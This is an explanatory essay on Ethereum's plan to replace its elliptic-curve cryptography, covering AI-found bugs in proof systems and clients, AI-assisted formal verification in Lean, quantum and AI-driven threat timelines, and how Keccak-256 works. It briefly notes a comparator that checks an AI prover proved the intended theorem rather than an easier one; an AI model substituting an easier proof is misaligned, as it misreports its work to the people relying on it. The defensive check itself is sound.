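Axiom first said that the flaw had been present since the code became public and that an outside audit had missed it, but corrected this in August. zkSecurity's *Audit of the Stwo-Cairo Verifier* had covered one component at one version, from July 2025, and that version was sound. StarkWare's developers introduced the flaw in June 2026 while reorganising the code, so Axiom's auditor must have caught it within about five days. The corrected account reflects better on human auditors but is more worrying for anyone planning a large rewrite, because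 a routine reorganisation had removed a check that the audit relied on.

Other flaws lasted much longer. In June 2026 the developers of Zcash, a private digital currency then worth about $8 billion, disclosed an error that could have let someone create unlimited counterfeit coins. It had survived four years of testing and audits, as Sun (2026) recounts in *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits*. A security researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes how the firm's AI auditor found a critical flaw in a library that comes with Axiom's OpenVM, though not in the proof system itself. People at zkSecurity validated the finding, and a later version of OpenVM fixed the flaw.

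Most of these reports come from companies that sell security work or have a product to promote, so their broader claims about AI deserve some skepticism. The individual flaws are easier to believe because the developers responsible for the code acknowledged and fixed them.

### Bugs in Ethereum's clients

AI has also found bugs in Ethereum's own software. Before the Fusaka upgrade in 2025, the security firm Octane entered a contest to find bugs in the clients. Its AI flagged possible bugs, and a pseudonymous researcher, Guhu, reviewed them. They submitted 17 issues, 16 of which client teams fixed, and finished fourth, according to DL News' *AI-powered audit uncovers 'high-severity' bug in Ethereum software*.

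Octane's AI also found a more serious bug in Nethermind, a client that nearly 40% of validators used. A malformed transaction could have stopped those validators from producing blocks for as long as it stayed in the queue. Since the protocol picks block proposers at random, Ethereum could have lost up to two in five blocks. Nethermind's developers fixed the bug before anyone exploited it, and the Foundation paid Octane $50,000.

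The Foundation's own AI agents found a bug in gossipsub, the software that consensus clients use to pass messages to each other. According to Unchained, a remote attacker could have used it to crash a validator's node and keep it offline until the operator restarted it. The developers have fixed this bug too.

Both bugs threatened Ethereum's ability to keep running, which is serious but easier to recover from than theft. Neither would have let anyone forge a signature or take someone's ether. Older methods also still find client bugs. Faridi (2026), in *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability*, credits several flaws fixed in July to independent testing by the security firm CertiK.

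The number of vulnerability reports has itself become a problem. The team behind Teku, another client, handles about 100 in a typical year, and EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026) reports that the number has risen sharply as AI has improved. The same engineers also review code, test it and prepare upgrades, and Consensys, their employer, thinks the workload could cause mistakes.

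### The risk of moving faster

The Foundation conceded in its November post that a faster rewrite "makes it easier to ship bugs". AI gives Ethereum's developers a reason to replace the cryptography quickly, but it also makes any mistake they leave in the replacement easier to exploit.

In September, before the announcement, the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) calculated that full protection by December 2029 would require a hard fork every 7.2 months on average, which it called "quite aggressive". It expected work on several forks to overlap and said the effort would need more security reviewers.

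In March 2026 an outside researcher spent a few days reading experimental software for Ethereum's new consensus design. *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)* (Singh, 2026) describes three flaws in LeanMultisig, which is meant to combine many hash-based signatures. One let someone reuse an old proof with different public data. Bugs are normal in experimental code, and early reviews are meant to find them, but these were in code surrounding a circuit that already had a machine-checked proof.

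The Foundation has made some choices that reduce the risk. Danga notes that Ethereum's clients already contain two common hash functions, Keccak-256 and SHA2-256, so choosing Keccak-256 means developers don't have to add a third. The Foundation also wants to test the validators' new cryptography heavily and release it as a complete design, because changing it afterwards would require a hard fork. Users' accounts could switch signature schemes without a hard fork.

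Developers can often repair a software bug within days of learning about it, but replacing a broken signature scheme across Ethereum would take years. That is a good reason to start the replacement early, but not to release it before testing is done, because an attacker who finds a bug first won't tell the developers.

### What the security team does

The Foundation's Protocol Security team looks for flaws in the clients, the network that connects them and the specifications they follow. According to Unlock Blockchain, a job posting for the team lists duties that include reviewing changes before hard forks, auditing code by hand, coordinating the disclosure of confirmed flaws and building tools for fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what goes wrong). The Foundation doesn't appear to have published the team's size before or after the doubling, so it is hard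 to say how much more work the team can now do.

The Ethereum Foundation also pays outsiders. A programme that began in late 2024 gave stipends to independent researchers, according to the Foundation's *ETH Rangers Program Recap* (2026). In June 2026 the Foundation hired the security firm QED to build AI agents that look for bugs in four clients and a networking library, as QED announced in *Building Security Agents for the Ethereum Protocol* (2026).

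*The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the team has run its own agents. Many agents examine the same code in parallel. Some turn a general suspicion into a precise claim, such as that the program trusts a particular field without checking it. Others try to trigger the failure, and others recheck the results and remove duplicates. The team counts a result as a finding only if it comes with a self-contained demonstration that works on the real code when someone other than its author runs it.

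Most results don't qualify. An agent might report a crash that happens only in a developer's test version, or one that depends on a value no attacker could supply. Agents are also poor at finding bugs that need several valid steps in an unusual order. Baxevanis gives no success rate for the Foundation's agents, but he cites a similar system at Anthropic that generated about a thousand reports. Experts reviewed the top-ranked reports and found about 86% of them correct. At the Foundation, a person makes the final decision on every finding.

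Hiring more people is therefore a sensible response, even though AI does much of the searching. zkSecurity has likewise observed that, across the field, AI has made bugs easy to find, while checking and repairing them remains slow.

### What different checks catch

Human auditors can notice that a design doesn't do what its designers intended, which is hard to detect with an automated test. But audits are slow, and each one covers only the version the auditors read. The first phase of zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026) took two consultants four weeks, and three more phases followed.

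The security team also checks Ethereum's independent clients against each other, by running the same transactions through about 80 copies of them every night. If the results differ, at least one client is probably wrong. The team caught the BN254 error this way in 2025. Having independent clients also means that a bug in one needn't stop the others on the live network, although a disagreement between them could split the chain.

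The comparison can't detect a mistake that every client shares. If they all treated 2100 as a leap year, for example, their answers would match. Shastry considers this the most dangerous blind spot. To reduce it, the team uses language models to turn the written rules into separate tests, which a client can fail even when its answer matches all the others.

The Foundation's bounty programme brings in reports of flaws that the team's own tests can't detect. About half of the recent valid reports concerned networking, which the nightly comparison doesn't cover. But the programme has also received a great many poor reports written with AI. The team now has AI agents rate each report and run any attached demonstration on an isolated machine before a person decides what to do with the report.

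### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Audits, bounties and tests find errors one at a time, while formal verification can rule out a whole class of them. Sun describes how Axiom did this for the part of OpenVM that proves Keccak-256 hashes.

A proof system like OpenVM represents a computation as a circuit, a set of equations that the values in a correct computation must satisfy. For example, Keccak often uses an operation called exclusive or, which takes two bits and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A circuit can express it as

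*c* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*

This works only if *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, so the circuit also needs the equations *a*(*a* − 1) = 0 and *b*(*b* − 1) = 0. If a programmer forgets the equation for *a*, a dishonest prover could set *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 and get *c* = −1, which isn't a bit. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem, because honest software never sets *a* to 2.

Axiom checked for missing equations in four steps:

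1. A program translated the circuit's equations from the production code into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs.
2. The team wrote a description in Lean of what Keccak should compute, based on NIST's published standard, and people checked that it matched.
3. An AI agent wrote a proof that the equations force the circuit to give the right answer.
4. Lean's kernel, the program at its core, checked each step of the proof. A second program, the comparator, checked that the agent had proved the theorem it was given and not an easier one.

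If a trace *t* is the full list of values that a prover supplies, the theorem is roughly:

For every *t*, if *t* satisfies the equations, then output(*t*) = Keccak(input(*t*)).

The guarantee covers every input, which testing could not do, because the central operation in Keccak-256 works on 1,600 bits and so has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible inputs. Sun writes that such a guarantee holds however powerful attackers' tools become. For missing equations in these circuits, that is true if the translation, the description of Keccak and the checking programs are all correct.

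The theorem rules out wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the circuit accepts every right one. A circuit with contradictory equations would accept nothing and still satisfy the theorem. zkSecurity points out that formal verification of these systems has so far focused almost entirely on ruling out false proofs. A validator who couldn't produce a valid proof would also have a problem, though it would be less dangerous than the circuit accepting a false one.

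The theorem also doesn't cover the rest of the system. The flaws in LeanMultisig were outside the verified circuit, and Starknet's developers had verified some of their circuits before the June flaw appeared. Baxevanis has found that AI agents discover more bugs in formally verified code than in mature code that people have audited heavily, because the proof may apply to a model that differs slightly from the program in use. A proof that a circuit computes Keccak correctly can't show that Keccak is hard to reverse, which remains an assumption.

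AI has made such proofs more practical. They used to be expensive because experts had to write every step, but Axiom's agent can work on one for a long time without supervision. Nobody has to trust the agent, because Lean checks its work. That is a big advantage over the AES attack found by Anthropic's model, which people had to check by hand. People still have to make sure that the theorem is the one they meant to prove.

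Buterin expects automated formal verification to become central to Ethereum's development after Hegotá, an upgrade planned for 2027, according to The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'* (2026). The Foundation already funds a project to verify zkEVMs, systems that prove Ethereum's transactions were processed correctly, and hopes to have bug-free ones by 2027. However, a security overview on the Foundation's zkEVM website warns that formal verification can be slow, and argues that Ethereum shouldn't wait for it before using zkEVMs to process more transactions. The overview also discusses requiring several different proofs of the same result, so that a flaw in one proof system couldn't by itself get a false result accepted.

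## Whether AI or quantum hardware sets the deadline

Ethereum's deadline for replacing its cryptography depends on when somebody could first break the elliptic curves, either with a quantum computer or with a better mathematical method on ordinary computers. AI's skill at finding bugs is a reason to test more, but it doesn't set that deadline.

The case for planning around the mathematical route combines points that the Foundation, Ethlabs and the Foundation researcher Justin Drake have made:

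1. A quantum attack needs a large new machine, and outsiders can watch companies try to build one.
2. A better mathematical method would run on computers that already exist, so it could arrive without warning, and AI makes such a discovery more likely.
3. Replacing Ethereum's cryptography takes years.
4. If a threat can arrive with less warning than the replacement takes, developers have to start before there is any warning.
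5. So the mathematical threat should set the pace, even if a quantum computer turns out to come first.

The argument holds only if a mathematical break is both unpredictable and likely enough in the next few years to matter. A meteorite could hit a house without warning, but the chance is too small for people to move because of it. People disagree about how likely a mathematical break is in that time.

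### What a quantum attack would need

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Physical qubits, the ones engineers build, are delicate devices such as superconducting circuits or single trapped atoms. Even good ones make roughly one error per thousand operations, which is far too many for Shor's algorithm. In March 2026, Google Quantum AI estimated that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would take about 1,200 qubits and 90 million steps of the most resource-intensive kind. At one error per thousand steps, those steps would produce about 90,000 errors.

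Google's 1,200 are therefore logical qubits. A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits that together store one qubit of information. The machine repeatedly checks the group for inconsistencies, and software identifies and corrects the errors. Larger groups fail less often if the physical qubits are reliable enough. Google estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, or about 400 for each logical qubit, and that such a machine could find a private key in minutes.

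Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 physical qubits. Google used almost all of them to store one logical qubit, which picked up an error about once every 700 rounds of checking. Other machines have more qubits, but in a February post on the blog of the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, Noda (2026) still described quantum computers as nowhere near able to run Shor's algorithm on real keys. IBM's 2025 roadmap includes a machine with 200 logical qubits in 2029 and one with 2,000 in 2033. If IBM keeps to that schedule, it will pass Google's figure of 1,200 logical qubits between those years.

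So outsiders can watch the hardware, as the argument assumes, but the forecast also depends on how large a machine an attacker needs, and that keeps changing. In 2017 researchers at Microsoft estimated that the same attack would take 2,330 logical qubits and about 126 billion resource-intensive steps. Google's estimate has half as many qubits and 1,400 times fewer steps, and all of that improvement came from better algorithms. Google kept its new circuits secret and published only a proof that it had them. Another team estimated in the same month that a machine made of trapped atoms could carry out the attack with tens of thousands of physical qubits, though it would take days.

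Someone tracking only quantum hardware would have missed all this. A mathematical discovery could also suddenly bring the quantum deadline closer, and AI could make that discovery, but someone would still have to build the quantum computer.

Forecasts of when that will happen vary a lot:

- In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave about a 20% chance that quantum computers would break today's cryptography before the end of 2030, and a median date of 2040.
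- In November 2025 he told a conference that elliptic curves could fall before the US presidential election of 2028.
- Drake, who was a co-author of Google's paper, put the chance that a quantum computer recovers a key on Ethereum's account curve by 2032 at 10% or more.
- Adam Back, a veteran Bitcoin developer, expected no real threat for 20 to 40 years.

Buterin's remark about 2028 described a possibility and came without a probability. The other forecasts put most of the risk after 2030.

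### What Drake and Buterin expect from AI

The forecasts for AI are earlier and vaguer. Drake says new attacks on elliptic curves could appear in 2027 to 2028 if AI keeps improving mathematical analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026). He expects these attacks to run on ordinary (classical) computers. A day later, on 2 December, EconoTimes reported that he thought weaknesses could emerge within months and advised the industry to "calmly begin planning for bunker mode".

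He gave a probability for 2032 but hasn't given one for this window, which makes it hard to test. If 2028 ends without an attack, he could have been wrong, or he could have been right that there was, say, a 10% risk.

Drake may know more than he has published. He said that the Foundation had set up a team to study attacks on elliptic curves and had given it access to unnamed advanced AI models. That makes his warning more credible, but the team might also find an attack before an attacker does, which would give some notice of the break.

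Drake also described a possible warning, in which a laboratory could announce that a break exists but withhold the method. He thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about nine months behind unreleased ones, so networks might have about that long to migrate before other people could find the method themselves.

Nine months is too short for the Foundation, which now aims to finish in the middle of 2028, about eighteen months away. If the discoveries that the US government disclosed on 2 December include an attack on Ethereum's curves, Drake's figure would put the danger point around September 2027. That figure is rough. Open models that match today's unreleased ones in general ability might still miss a particular idea, but searchers who know that an attack exists have a big advantage over those who don't.

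Drake wanted a fast post-quantum upgrade for commercial reasons before AI became his main argument for one. In Bankless' *Ethereum’s Quantum Strategy with Justin Drake* (2026), a March interview, he said he no longer saw the upgrade as a hurdle but as an opportunity. Ethereum could become the first global financial system safe from quantum computers, which would be a natural selling point. His argument could still be right, but this motive is a reason to want other people's estimates.

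Buterin's warning of 8 October was mostly about lattice-based cryptography. Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* that he thought AI-assisted mathematics could uncover weaknesses in it that human researchers had missed. The schemes at risk included the US standard ML-DSA. He wanted developers to reduce their exposure to cryptography that might fail, but cautioned holders against rushing to move their funds.

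His concern affects the choice of replacement more than the deadline. If quantum computers were the only threat, Ethereum could adopt ML-DSA. If AI might also break lattice-based schemes like ML-DSA, Ethereum could spend years migrating to one and soon have to migrate again.

### Working out the deadline

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a simple test for whether a migration is late. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay protected after the migration, *y* the years the migration takes, and *z* the years until someone can break the old system. There is a problem if

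*x* + *y* > *z*

For signatures, *x* is close to zero, because nobody gains much by forging an elliptic-curve signature once Ethereum has stopped accepting them. Someone with the validators' old keys could still write a false history of the period before the upgrade, but new nodes already guard against this by starting from a recent block they trust.

*x* can be large for secrets. An attacker can record an encrypted message today and read it once the tools to decrypt it exist, and no later upgrade can protect the recorded copy. For this reason, *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* treats long-lived secrets as more urgent than signatures. Industry has mostly worked in that order too. Chrome, iMessage, AWS and Cloudflare introduced post-quantum methods for agreeing on secret keys before turning to signatures.

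Ethereum's accounts and payments are public, so the network has few secrets for an attacker to record, except in applications that hide who paid whom. Public keys are the useful thing to collect from the rest of Ethereum, and an attacker can try to break one for as long as its owner keeps using it.

The table applies Mosca's test starting from December 2026. The Foundation's September plan aimed for full protection by December 2029, and finishing in December 2028 would miss the new target by about six months. The break dates come from the forecasts above. The last two columns are for an application that must keep secrets for ten years after the migration.

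| Assumed break | Signatures, finished Dec 2028 | Signatures, finished Dec 2029 | Ten-year secrets, finished Dec 2028 | Ten-year secrets, finished Dec 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2027 | 1 year late | 2 years late | 11 years late | 12 years late |
| Dec 2028 | No margin | 1 year late | 10 years late | 11 years late |
| Dec 2030 | 2 years to spare | 1 year to spare | 8 years late | 9 years late |
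| Dec 2032 | 4 years to spare | 3 years to spare | 6 years late | 7 years late |
| Dec 2040 | 12 years to spare | 11 years to spare | 2 years to spare | 1 year to spare |

The old plan for signatures was good enough for every quantum forecast except Buterin's remark about 2028, but Drake's window for AI makes December 2029 look late.

But if a break comes in 2027, Ethereum won't be ready on either schedule, and even the new plan's mid-2028 target is well inside the period he worries about. A faster upgrade can therefore reduce the risk he describes but can't remove it. Anyone who takes 2027 seriously should also want a tested emergency plan, such as the recovery fork Buterin outlined in 2024.

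Mosca's test needs a date for the break, and nobody has one for a mathematical discovery. It may be more realistic to suppose that each year brings the same chance *p* of a break. If the upgrade takes *t* years, the chance that a break comes before it is finished is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

| Chance of a break each year | Before Dec 2028 | Before Dec 2029 | Risk avoided by finishing a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
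| 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 percentage point |
| 5% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 4.5 points |
| 10% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 8.1 points |

These percentages are only illustrations, but they show how AI could be the better reason to hurry even if a quantum computer is much more likely to break the curves eventually. Most of the quantum risk comes after 2030 because somebody has to build the machine first. Finishing in 2028 instead of 2029 therefore avoids very little of it. The AI risk, if there is one, already exists, and every year of delay adds to it.

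I think this is a better defence of the Foundation's position than a ranking of dates. It also helps show how much haste is justified. If the yearly chance is 1%, finishing a year early avoids about one percentage point of risk, and a rushed upgrade could easily add more than that through bugs. At 10% a year, the Foundation can justify moving much faster.

### What is known about elliptic curves

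No published method comes close to breaking a 256-bit curve on ordinary computers, but the theory has started to advance. In late October, researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, published a classical algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, which kjfriedo describes as subexponential in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. A paper dated 24 November presents another such algorithm. It drew enough attention that Satoru Kanno, a Japanese technology executive, wrote *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* to examine whether ECDSA had really been broken.

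"Subexponential" describes how the number of steps in an attack grows as keys get longer, and a subexponential attack can still be useless at the key sizes people use. Suppose the ordinary attack on an *n*-bit curve takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20√*n*). These formulas are made up for illustration and don't come from either paper. At 1,600 bits the two attacks take the same number of steps, and above that the new one takes fewer. At 256 bits the ordinary attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one 2³²⁰, so an attacker would still use the ordinary one.

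EconoTimes reports that existing computers cannot use one subexponential finding against wallets. It also reports that the chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing private keys, saw no immediate threat from the finding.

Shoup's lower bound rules out subexponential methods that only add and compare points, so any subexponential method must use some of the curve's other structure. If such methods exist even in theory, they weaken the usual reassurance that nobody has found any structure worth exploiting in well-chosen curves.

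The designers of Ethereum's account curve, secp256k1, chose an equation with an extra symmetry that lets software do some point multiplications with very little computation, and wallets use this to run faster. Drake thinks the symmetry may also make the curve more vulnerable. In published attacks it reduces the work by less than a factor of two, or under one bit of security, but an AI system could look for a way to exploit it further.

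The results on lattices are weaker evidence. An attack on structured lattices exploits regularities in a grid of points, and elliptic curves don't have that grid. But a model that found an idea for an attack that specialists had missed in one field might do the same in another. A few successes aren't enough to estimate how likely that is, especially when laboratories don't have to publish their failures.

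The unpublished discoveries could settle the matter if the people who know about them described them. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, tried to infer what they are from the wording of the NSA's advice. He argued that the attack is probably classical, because a new quantum algorithm wouldn't be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the agency mentioned no such advance. He also noticed that the NSA's list of methods for operators to look for includes the common 256-bit curves and pairing-based cryptography, but not RSA, and concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

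Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident about what to infer from the same list, because the list matches the NSA's earlier guidance and could have looked the same without a new attack. This is a good objection to the conclusion about 256-bit curves, but it doesn't affect Valsorda's other inference, that the attack is classical. That inference matters more for deciding whether quantum hardware sets the deadline.

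People with more information were no more precise. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who confirmed that his company had been briefed and called the matter urgent. Prince told people to assume that it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, and suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name than "post-quantum" for the new standards. His advice on RSA doesn't match a rumour repeated in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) that 256-bit curves fall to 85 bits of security and RSA is unaffected. Prince may simply have been urging caution.

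The best public evidence for the Foundation's view is its warning about BN254, which Drake wrote with his colleague Antonio Sanso. Drake added that well-resourced adversaries could already carry out an attack, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026). If he is right, ordinary computers can break at least one curve that protects real money before quantum computers can.

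By the scale Drake had given four days earlier, BN254's estimated 100 bits of security should have been too strong for any government to break. Either something has removed a good part of that margin, or the Foundation has chosen to be very cautious. The Foundation hasn't published an attack, and CoinLab found no report that anyone had used one.

Cost may explain how BN254 could be unsafe while ordinary wallets, which use a curve of about the same size, are fine. Cook estimates that breaking 85 bits would cost about $100 million, plausibly between $10 million and $1 billion. Nobody would spend that to break into a typical wallet, but Tornado Cash held about $444 million, and Drake said a single forged proof could drain it. This explanation assumes that the rumour is roughly true and applies to both curves, which nobody has confirmed.

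If attacks are that expensive at first, different parts of Ethereum have different deadlines. A validator's minimum deposit is worth about $46,000, so a thief would lose money breaking validators' keys one at a time, though a hostile government might accept the loss. KZG commitments all depend on one secret number, so a single successful attack on it would affect every blob. The rollup data in these blobs could therefore need new cryptography sooner than most people's accounts.

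### The sceptics

Bitcoin's developers have been more reserved than Ethereum's. Halvorsen reports a statement by nine of them, which is a useful correction to claims that somebody has already broken Bitcoin. But the nine had no private information, so we can't learn much from their statement about a discovery whose details are secret.

US officials know what the companies found, so their statement that there is no "immediate and widespread threat" is better evidence. Valsorda points out that this wording does not rule out an immediate but limited threat, such as an attack only a few organisations could afford. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

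Sceptics can also point out that elliptic curves have survived for forty years. But that record covers only human attempts to break them, so it is consistent with a wide range of estimates of what AI could do. Two people who put the yearly chance of a break at 1% and 10% could accept all the same published facts and still disagree completely about how much risk to take in upgrading faster.

Hurst and Valsorda disagree about whether 256-bit curves are in trouble, but Hurst doesn't think they need to agree. Both want the move to post-quantum cryptography to go faster. Hurst also wants systems that can change algorithms again without an outage, in case the next algorithm fails too. That is easier for a company that controls its own servers than for Ethereum, where every change to the validators' signatures needs a hard fork.

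If a mathematical discovery, perhaps by an AI, could break elliptic curves without warning, another could break their replacement the same way. Moving faster wouldn't remove that risk, so the Foundation has to choose a replacement with less mathematical structure for a human or an AI to exploit.

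## Why hash functions, and how Keccak-256 works

The Foundation wants to build the replacements from hash functions. Halvorsen reports that Buterin on 6 December described the roadmap as already reworked toward hash functions. A hash function only has to scramble its input, while elliptic-curve, lattice and isogeny schemes need algebra that preserves certain relations.

### What a hash function has to resist

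If *H*(*m*) is the fingerprint of a message *m*, cryptographers want *H* to have three properties:

- **Preimage resistance.** Given only a fingerprint *h*, nobody can find a message *m* with *H*(*m*) = *h*.
- **Second-preimage resistance.** Given a message *m*, nobody can find a different message with the same fingerprint.
- **Collision resistance.** Nobody can find any two different messages with the same fingerprint.

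Collisions must exist, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ fingerprints and far more possible messages. The function is secure as long as finding a collision takes too much work to be practical.

An attacker can't break an ideal 256-bit hash function any faster than by trying messages. Finding a preimage or second preimage takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries. Finding a collision takes only about 2¹²⁸, because the attacker can compare every fingerprint with every other. That many messages form about 2²⁵⁵ pairs, and each pair has one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of matching. The same effect makes a shared birthday likely in a group of 23 people.

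Collision resistance tends to fail before a hash function's other security properties. Researchers published a SHA-1 collision in 2017, but nobody has a practical way to find SHA-1 preimages. The difference matters to Ethereum because collisions mainly help an attacker who can prepare both messages, for example by getting a harmless contract approved and then substituting a harmful one. Second preimages would be worse, since they would let someone replace an existing honest record.

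### Why signatures need little else

A hash function is enough to prove identity once. Alice picks a random secret *s* and publishes its hash, *H*(*s*). Later she reveals *s*, and anyone can hash it and compare. To impersonate her before then, someone would have to find a preimage, an input that hashes to *H*(*s*). *SPHINCS minus*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, explains that full hash-based signatures also rely on hashes being easy to compute but hard to invert. The signer commits to many secrets by hashing them, and each signature reveals some of them.

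Such schemes also need fingerprints that look random, so that the signer can generate all those secrets from one short seed. The SNARKs that will compress validators' signatures rely on the Fiat-Shamir transform, which is safe only if a dishonest prover can't choose inputs that make the hash produce questions it can cheat on. None of the three properties guarantees this, but BLS signatures already depend on a similar assumption when they turn a vote into a point on the curve.

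Anyone can check an elliptic-curve signature because the rule for adding points links the two keys, and Shor's algorithm exploits the same rule. In a typical lattice scheme the public key contains a table of numbers *A* and a list

*t* = *As* + *e*

where the private key *s* and the errors *e* consist of small whole numbers. Without the errors, anyone could recover *s* with the school method for simultaneous equations. To save space, schemes such as ML-DSA let one row determine a whole block of *A*, and the attack that Anthropic published in November exploits this kind of regularity. Isogeny schemes need structure too, since the map they hide has to preserve addition.

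There is also a theoretical argument for hashes. John Rompel proved in 1990 that secure signatures are possible if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Conversely, no signature scheme could be secure without one-way functions. Hash-based signatures therefore start from the weakest assumption that could work, although his theorem doesn't establish whether Keccak in particular is one-way.

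The Foundation also argues, more practically, that Ethereum already depends on its hash function, so using it for signatures adds no new security assumption. ECDSA and ML-DSA both hash the message before signing it, so each fails if either its hash function or its underlying algebraic problem is broken. If the hash function and the lattice problem each had an independent 1% chance of being broken in some period, a lattice signature such as ML-DSA would have about a 2% chance of failing, and a hash-based one 1%.

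The point holds for Ethereum as a whole but less clearly for its individual parts. Validators' software mostly uses SHA2-256 today, so breaking Keccak-256 wouldn't by itself let anyone forge their votes, though it might after the upgrade.

### From message to fingerprint

Four cryptographers, Guido Bertoni, Joan Daemen, Michaël Peeters and Gilles Van Assche, designed Keccak in 2008. NIST chose it in October 2012 as the winner of a public competition for a new standard, according to the timeline in NIST's *SHA-3 standardization*. Its design is a sponge, which first absorbs the message into a large internal state and then squeezes out the fingerprint. CryptoHives' *NIST FIPS 202* sets out the steps, which for Keccak-256 are:

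1. **Padding.** The software adds a 1 bit, as many 0 bits as it needs, and a final 1 bit, to make the length a multiple of 1,088 bits, or 136 bytes. A message of 300 bytes grows to 408 bytes, which is three blocks.
2. **Setting up the state.** The state has 1,600 bits, all zero at first. Message blocks enter through 1,088 of them, called the rate. The other 512, called the capacity, never come into direct contact with the message.
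3. **Absorbing.** The software combines the first block with the rate by exclusive or, then applies a fixed permutation called Keccak-f to all 1,600 bits. It repeats this for every block.
4. **Output.** After the last permutation, the first 256 bits of the state are the fingerprint.

A permutation here is a rule that never sends two different states to the same result, so anyone can also run Keccak-f backwards. The hash is still hard to reverse because the fingerprint shows only 256 of the state's 1,600 bits. An attacker could guess the other 1,344 and work backwards, but for a one-block message the capacity must come out as 512 zeros, which happens for only about one guess in 2⁵¹². Trying messages forwards takes far less work, but still requires 2²⁵⁶ tries.

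The capacity also protects longer messages. If an attacker found two messages that left the same 512 bits in the capacity, they could choose the next block of each to cancel any difference in the rate and produce a collision. Finding such a pair takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries, far more than the roughly 2¹²⁸ needed to find a collision in the 256-bit fingerprint directly, so the fingerprint's length limits collision resistance.

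### The 24 rounds

Keccak-f arranges the state as a five-by-five grid of lanes, each 64 bits long, and applies the same five operations 24 times.

| Operation | What it does | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | Combines each bit with the parities of two nearby columns of five bits | One changed bit becomes 11 |
| ρ (rho) | Rotates each lane by its own fixed distance | Spreads changes along the lanes |
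| π (pi) | Moves the lanes to new places in the grid | Mixes bits that had been in separate rows and columns |
| χ (chi) | Replaces each bit *a* with *a* ⊕ ((not *b*) and *c*), where *b* and *c* are the next two bits in its row | Makes the equations nonlinear |
| ι (iota) | Combines one lane with a constant that varies from round to round | Breaks the symmetry between positions and between rounds |

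The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or. Chi is the only operation that multiplies bits, since "and" is multiplication when the bits are 0 and 1. Without it, every output bit would be a sum of input bits, and a laptop could solve for the message almost instantly. Chi introduces products of up to two bits in the first round. That limit doubles each round, reaching 16 bits after four rounds and 1,024 after ten, when the equations would be too long for anyone to write down.

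Iota is simple but essential, because the other four operations treat all positions along a lane alike. Without it, a state whose lanes each repeated the same 32 bits twice would keep that pattern through every round. Some of the best recent attacks start from nearly symmetric states of this kind and try to control the differences that iota introduces.

### Ethereum's version and where it is used

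Keccak-256 differs from SHA3-256 only in the padding. When NIST turned Keccak into a standard, it added the bits 01 to the end of each message before the padding. *Some notes on SHA-3* (2014) explains that this keeps SHA3-256 separate from other functions that use the same permutation. In code, the first byte of padding is usually 0x06 for SHA3-256 and 0x01 for Keccak-256. This changes every fingerprint completely. For an empty message, the Keccak-256 fingerprint begins c5d24601 and the SHA3-256 fingerprint begins a7ffc6f8.

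Ethereum launched in July 2015. NIST published the final *SHA-3 Standard* (2015) in August, long after Ethereum's developers had settled on the original padding. Programmers still mix up the names, and the description of the Ethereum Foundation's *eth-hash* library notes that people "sometimes (erroneously)" call its function SHA3. The extra padding bits in SHA3-256 make no known difference to security, so research on it applies to Ethereum's version too.

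An Ethereum address is the last 160 bits of the Keccak-256 fingerprint of a public key. Ethereum's record of accounts is a tree of fingerprints, built by hashing each account's data and then hashing groups of fingerprints together until only one, the root, remains. Every block contains the root, and anyone who has the root can check an account's balance with a short list of other fingerprints. Smart contracts, the programs that run on Ethereum, use Keccak-256 to compute where to store data, and can also call it directly.

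### Security against ordinary and quantum computers

The table gives the approximate number of steps for the best general attacks, which would work on any 256-bit hash function.

| Attacker's goal | Ordinary computer | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸, with Grover's algorithm |
| Second preimage | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸, with Grover's algorithm |
| Collision | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁸⁵, with the Brassard-Høyer-Tapp algorithm and enormous memory |

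Grover's algorithm searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps. It works on any search problem without exploiting the problem's structure, so it gains much less than Shor's algorithm does against elliptic curves. Project Eleven's *quantum attack vectors in ethereum* concludes that hashes remain safe at their current sizes.

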